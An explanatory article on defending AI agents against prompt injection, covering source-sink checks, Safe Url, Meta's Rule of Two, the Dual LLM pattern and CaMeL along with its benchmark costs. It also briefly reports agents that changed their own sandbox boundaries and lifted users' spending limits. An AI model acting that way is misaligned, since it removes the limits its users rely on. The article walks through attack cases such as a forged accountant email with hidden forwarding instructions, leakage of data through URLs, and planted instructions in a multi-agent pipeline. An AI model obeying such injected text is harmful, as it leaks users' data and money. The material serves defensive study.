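OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from software security, to decide where to put controls. A source is anything through which an attacker can influence the agent, such as an incoming email or a web page. A sink is something the agent can do that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message or following a link. An attack needs both, so the developer traces the paths from sources to sinks and puts checks on them.

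Checking sinks avoids some of the false alarms that make filters burdensome. A filter has to classify every item the agent reads, and nearly all of them are harmless. A check on outgoing email runs only when the agent tries to send a message, and it can apply a fairly simple test, such as whether the user has written to this address before.

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send my accountant my tax return. Her address is in her latest email." An attacker has already sent an email that appears to come from the accountant's office. It gives a false address for documents and contains hidden instructions to forward the rest of the inbox there too. The false address is harder to stop than the hidden instructions, because it corrupts an action the user asked for instead of adding a new one.

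### Links that carry data

An agent can also leak data by loading a web address that contains it, as in the EchoLeak attack. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the company's check, called Safe Url:

1. A crawler, like the ones search engines use, lists the addresses it finds on the public web. It has no access to anybody's conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to load an address, the software looks for that exact address in the list.
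3. If the list contains it, the agent loads the page. The address existed independently of the conversation, so it probably doesn't contain the user's data.
4. If the list doesn't contain it, the software tells the agent to try another website, or warns the user and asks for approval.

OpenAI considered allowing only well-known websites, but many of them redirect visitors, so a link can begin on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, and people would learn to click through them without thinking. Safe Url still produces some warnings. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to a website that has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it.

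OpenAI claims only that the check stops data from leaking quietly through the address itself. Suppose an attacker publishes 10,000 pages, one for each possible four-digit code, and waits for the crawler to list them. If an agent then opens the page matching the user's code, it leaks the code through a public address, unless another safeguard stops it. Each page opened this way reveals very little, so the check would still make it much harder to steal a whole document.

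In the accountant example, Safe Url would not help, because the assistant would be sending an email. Each sink needs its own check.

### Logging out and asking first

Websites do not recognize a logged-out agent as the user, so it cannot access the user's accounts. By default, the agent in Atlas works in the user's own browser, and OpenAI describes it as using the same "space, context, and data" as the user. The attack that hijacked Comet through a Reddit comment depended on the agent opening the user's Perplexity account and Gmail inbox, which a logged-out agent could not have done.

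Logging out makes little difference when the task is to compare prices or read the news, but it makes the accountant's request impossible because the agent can't reach the mailbox.

Alternatively, the agent can stay logged in and ask before it does anything important. The user would probably notice a request to forward the whole inbox. But a request to send the tax return to an address with the accountant's name in it would look exactly like what the user wanted, and many people would approve it.

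Repetition makes this worse. If an assistant asks for approval ten times a day and meets one attack every three years, the user will approve about 11,000 harmless actions before the dangerous one. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warned that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises the possibility in its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that some confirmation requests merely "create the illusion of oversight". Confirmations are worth having only if they are rare and show the user something they can check.

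### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple way to decide when a person has to be involved. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate externally

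An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but C also covers actions that do harm without sending anything out, such as deleting files.

Meta applied the rule to an email assistant, and the same three versions can be applied to the accountant's email. With only B and C, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so the attacker's email never reaches it unless the attacker has hijacked the accountant's real mailbox. With only A and C, the assistant reads the email but has no private data, so it cannot send the tax return to anyone. With only A and B, it can write only to trusted recipients, or must have a person check the draft. The false address then triggers a check, and the user has to notice that the address is wrong.

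An agent's limits can sometimes change during a task. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The rule doesn't remove every danger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports that Ariel Fogel told the conference that researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties. The bank assistant that Blue41 tested is an example, since it could not move money but could still show the customer a phishing message.

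Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't fit some of the uses people want most, such as background processes, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective.

### A planner that never reads the mail

A stricter approach keeps the attacker's text away from the model that decides what to do. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It stores its answers under labels, such as "address 1", and the privileged model can tell the software to use "address 1" without seeing what it contains.

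This stops the extra instruction in the accountant's email, because only the quarantined model reads the email and that model can't forward anything. But the false address still works. The quarantined model finds it in the email and stores it as "address 1", and the privileged model sends the tax return there.

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw and designed CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. For the accountant's request, it would go roughly like this:

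1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program: fetch the accountant's latest email, have the quarantined model find an address in it, fetch the tax return, and send it to that address.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. Nothing in the email can add a step.
3. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from. The address came from an email, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted.
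4. Before sending, the interpreter applies a rule that email may go only to trusted recipients. The address fails, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

The user may still have to judge whether the address is right. But CaMeL asks only when an untrusted value is about to reach a sink, and it can explain that the address came from an email and that the user hasn't approved it. If the user had told the assistant to use the address in their contacts, CaMeL might not have needed to ask.

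The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the truth of what it writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

### What CaMeL costs

In later tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks but also prevented some legitimate work, especially with its data rules on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, using two models, with the data rules on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a rival defence on all 97 of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models, from the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Claude Fable 5, in groups of cooperating agents with fixed plans but no data rules. Ilia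 Shumailov, a member of that team, also helped design CaMeL.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, fixed plan only | 5 of 622 | 67% and 71% |
| Garby and colleagues, plan and data rules | 0 of 588 | 37.5% with both models |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, fixed plans only | 0.2%, against 12.9% without CaMeL | 21.6 percentage points fewer than without CaMeL |

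The task completion rates are uncertain. Sixteen banking tasks is a small sample, the rival defence in the third row belongs to the people who ran the test, and the last row's tasks come from a separate benchmark of industrial work. With the rival defence, the agent completed 61% of the ordinary tasks, though a few attacks got through.

Fixing the plan provides most of the protection, with a moderate loss of usefulness. Garby and colleagues calculated that about two-thirds of the banking attacks need a tool that the plan for the user's task would never include. The data rules stop most of the remaining attacks, but they roughly halved the number of tasks completed.

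CaMeL reduced task completion by 13.4 points, instead of 21.6, for the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. But it added almost no security on this test, because those models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. The test uses a fixed set of attacks, though, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a result of zero doesn't show immunity to attackers who adapt. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the email.

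### Tasks that no plan can protect

Some tasks require the agent to act on a document's contents. If the user says "pay the bill in this file", the agent has to get the payee from the file. A criminal who swaps the file gets paid, even though the agent has followed its plan correctly. This is the same fraud as business email compromise (BEC), except that the criminal deceives an agent instead of a person.

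Garby and colleagues built an agent that tries to handle such tasks. Its planning model can approve certain uses of untrusted data before it has seen any of that data. The agent completed between 65% and 75% of the banking tasks, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both used a false payment request in a file that the user had asked the agent to act on. When the researchers removed the model's power to approve uses of data in advance, the agent could no longer be fooled this way, but it also couldn't do such tasks.

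Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to restrict, because a click on a point of the screen could mean anything, unlike a call to a tool named "send email". Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had a model write the entire plan before it saw the screen, with branches for whatever might appear. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five in AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unrestricted ones. An attacker could still put a fake cookie notice in an advert, so that the agent followed its branch for closing cookie notices and clicked on the advert.

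Protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider, and another sent the messages. CaMeL protected all three agents, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as coming from its user, so it wrote a plan that included the outsider.

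The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. After that change, no attack succeeded in their tests, but the share of tasks completed fell by another 3.2 points on average.

### How much of this has reached real products?

Widely used products have adopted parts of these designs, but the main planning model usually still reads untrusted text. Google added a separate model to Chrome, the User Alignment Critic, which it says the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired. Chrome's planning model still reads the web page, which Google acknowledges makes it "inherently vulnerable". The Critic receives only a description of each proposed action, according to Google Cloud, and vetoes any that don't fit the user's goal. Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task.

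If the Chrome agent read the accountant's email, the Critic would probably veto forwarding the inbox. But it might well approve sending the tax return to the false address, because the user asked to send the return and the Critic can't see where the address came from. SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* describes Google's aim as making attacks difficult and costly, a more modest goal than CaMeL's.

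CaMeL started as a research prototype. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists the work it needed before companies could rely on it, including protection against malicious text in the user's request and against leaks through side channels such as timing. Garby and colleagues later found a way to leak a secret through a branch of the program that never runs. Somebody also has to write the data rules and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he is deeply nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

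Simpler limits are often optional. The security company Sophos notes that OpenClaw, a personal agent, can run its tools in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts what they can reach. The user has to switch it on, and OpenClaw's documentation says it isn't a perfect boundary.

Badly chosen limits can even help the attacker. Fogel said that allow-lists, which let an agent run certain commands without asking, had made some attacks easier because the attacker needed only commands already on the list. A coding agent that may install packages without approval may install the attacker's package the same way. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox, and agents in the Cornell Tech and Yale tests were able to lift their users' spending limits. A limit works only if the agent can't alter it, which is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends enforcing limits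 outside the model.

### Why people tolerate card fraud

Payment cards are a better model for agents than spam, because each fraud can be expensive and people use cards anyway. They can do so because banks cap spending, decline payments that look suspicious and can often reverse disputed ones, and because somebody other than the cardholder usually pays for fraud. In the United States, federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, and card network rules divide most of the remaining losses between banks and shops. The companies that could prevent fraud therefore have a financial reason to do so.

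Agents can already have spending caps. A user can give a shopping agent a virtual card with a $100 limit, and the bank will decline any charge above that no matter what the agent has read. Whether the damage can be undone depends on what the agent did.

| Harm | Can anyone undo it? | What would limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Often, through a dispute | A cap that the bank enforces |
| Bank transfer | Sometimes, if a bank freezes the money in time | A daily limit and a delay on new recipients |
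| Cryptocurrency transfer | Only if the recipient sends it back | A small balance |
| Deleted files | Yes, if a backup exists | Backups that the agent can't reach |
| Stolen password or key | Partly, by replacing it | Keys that expire quickly |
| Embarrassing email | Only before it leaves | A delay before sending |
| Leaked documents | No | Keeping the agent away from the documents or from outsiders |

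A delay is a simple way to make some actions reversible. If an assistant held outgoing mail to new addresses for an hour, the user could stop the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration, but only if somebody checked the outbox in that time.

Who pays for the losses when an agent is hijacked is mostly unsettled. A bank might argue that a user who gave an agent a card had authorised its payments, even the ones an attacker chose. Vendors could remove much of the worry by offering refunds. In the earlier mailbox example, about 200 users in a million each lose $50,000 a year. Refunding them would cost $10 million a year, or $10 per user, which a vendor could add to the subscription price. Like a bank, the vendor would then have a financial reason to reduce losses. It would also have to deal with false claims. And a refund can't make a leaked medical record private again.

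### Which agents can be made safe enough?

Shopping agents with capped cards come closest to spam's conditions, because each miss loses little money and a bank can often reverse the charge. The cap protects the user more than it discourages the attacker. At a 0.2% success rate, a $100 theft is worth an average of 20 cents per attempt, about 20,000 times what a spammer could afford to spend on an email. Capped agents might therefore attract many attacks. But a user could face about 50 attacks a year, 150 times the rate assumed earlier for a personal agent, before the expected loss reached $10.

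Logged-out research agents are also a good fit, since they can leak little beyond what the user types in. So are customer-service agents with refund limits, as long as they can see only the records of the customer they are talking to. A coding agent also fits if it works in a sandbox without passwords or keys and a person reviews its changes before anyone uses them. An email assistant that drafts replies, and sends them on its own only to people the user already knows, is a reasonable compromise. It can still be fooled into writing something false, and an attacker who has taken over a contact's account could receive something private.

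Limits can't make a missed attack nearly as harmless as a missed spam email when an agent combines private data, strangers' text and freedom to act. Such agents include an assistant that answers all of someone's email, an agent that pays whatever invoices arrive, and a company agent that works through customer records overnight with nobody to ask. CaMeL would make each of them safer, but its rules would forbid or interrupt much of what makes them useful. Without such rules, their safety depends on the model resisting every serious attack, and one failure could do far more harm than wasting a few seconds of somebody's time.
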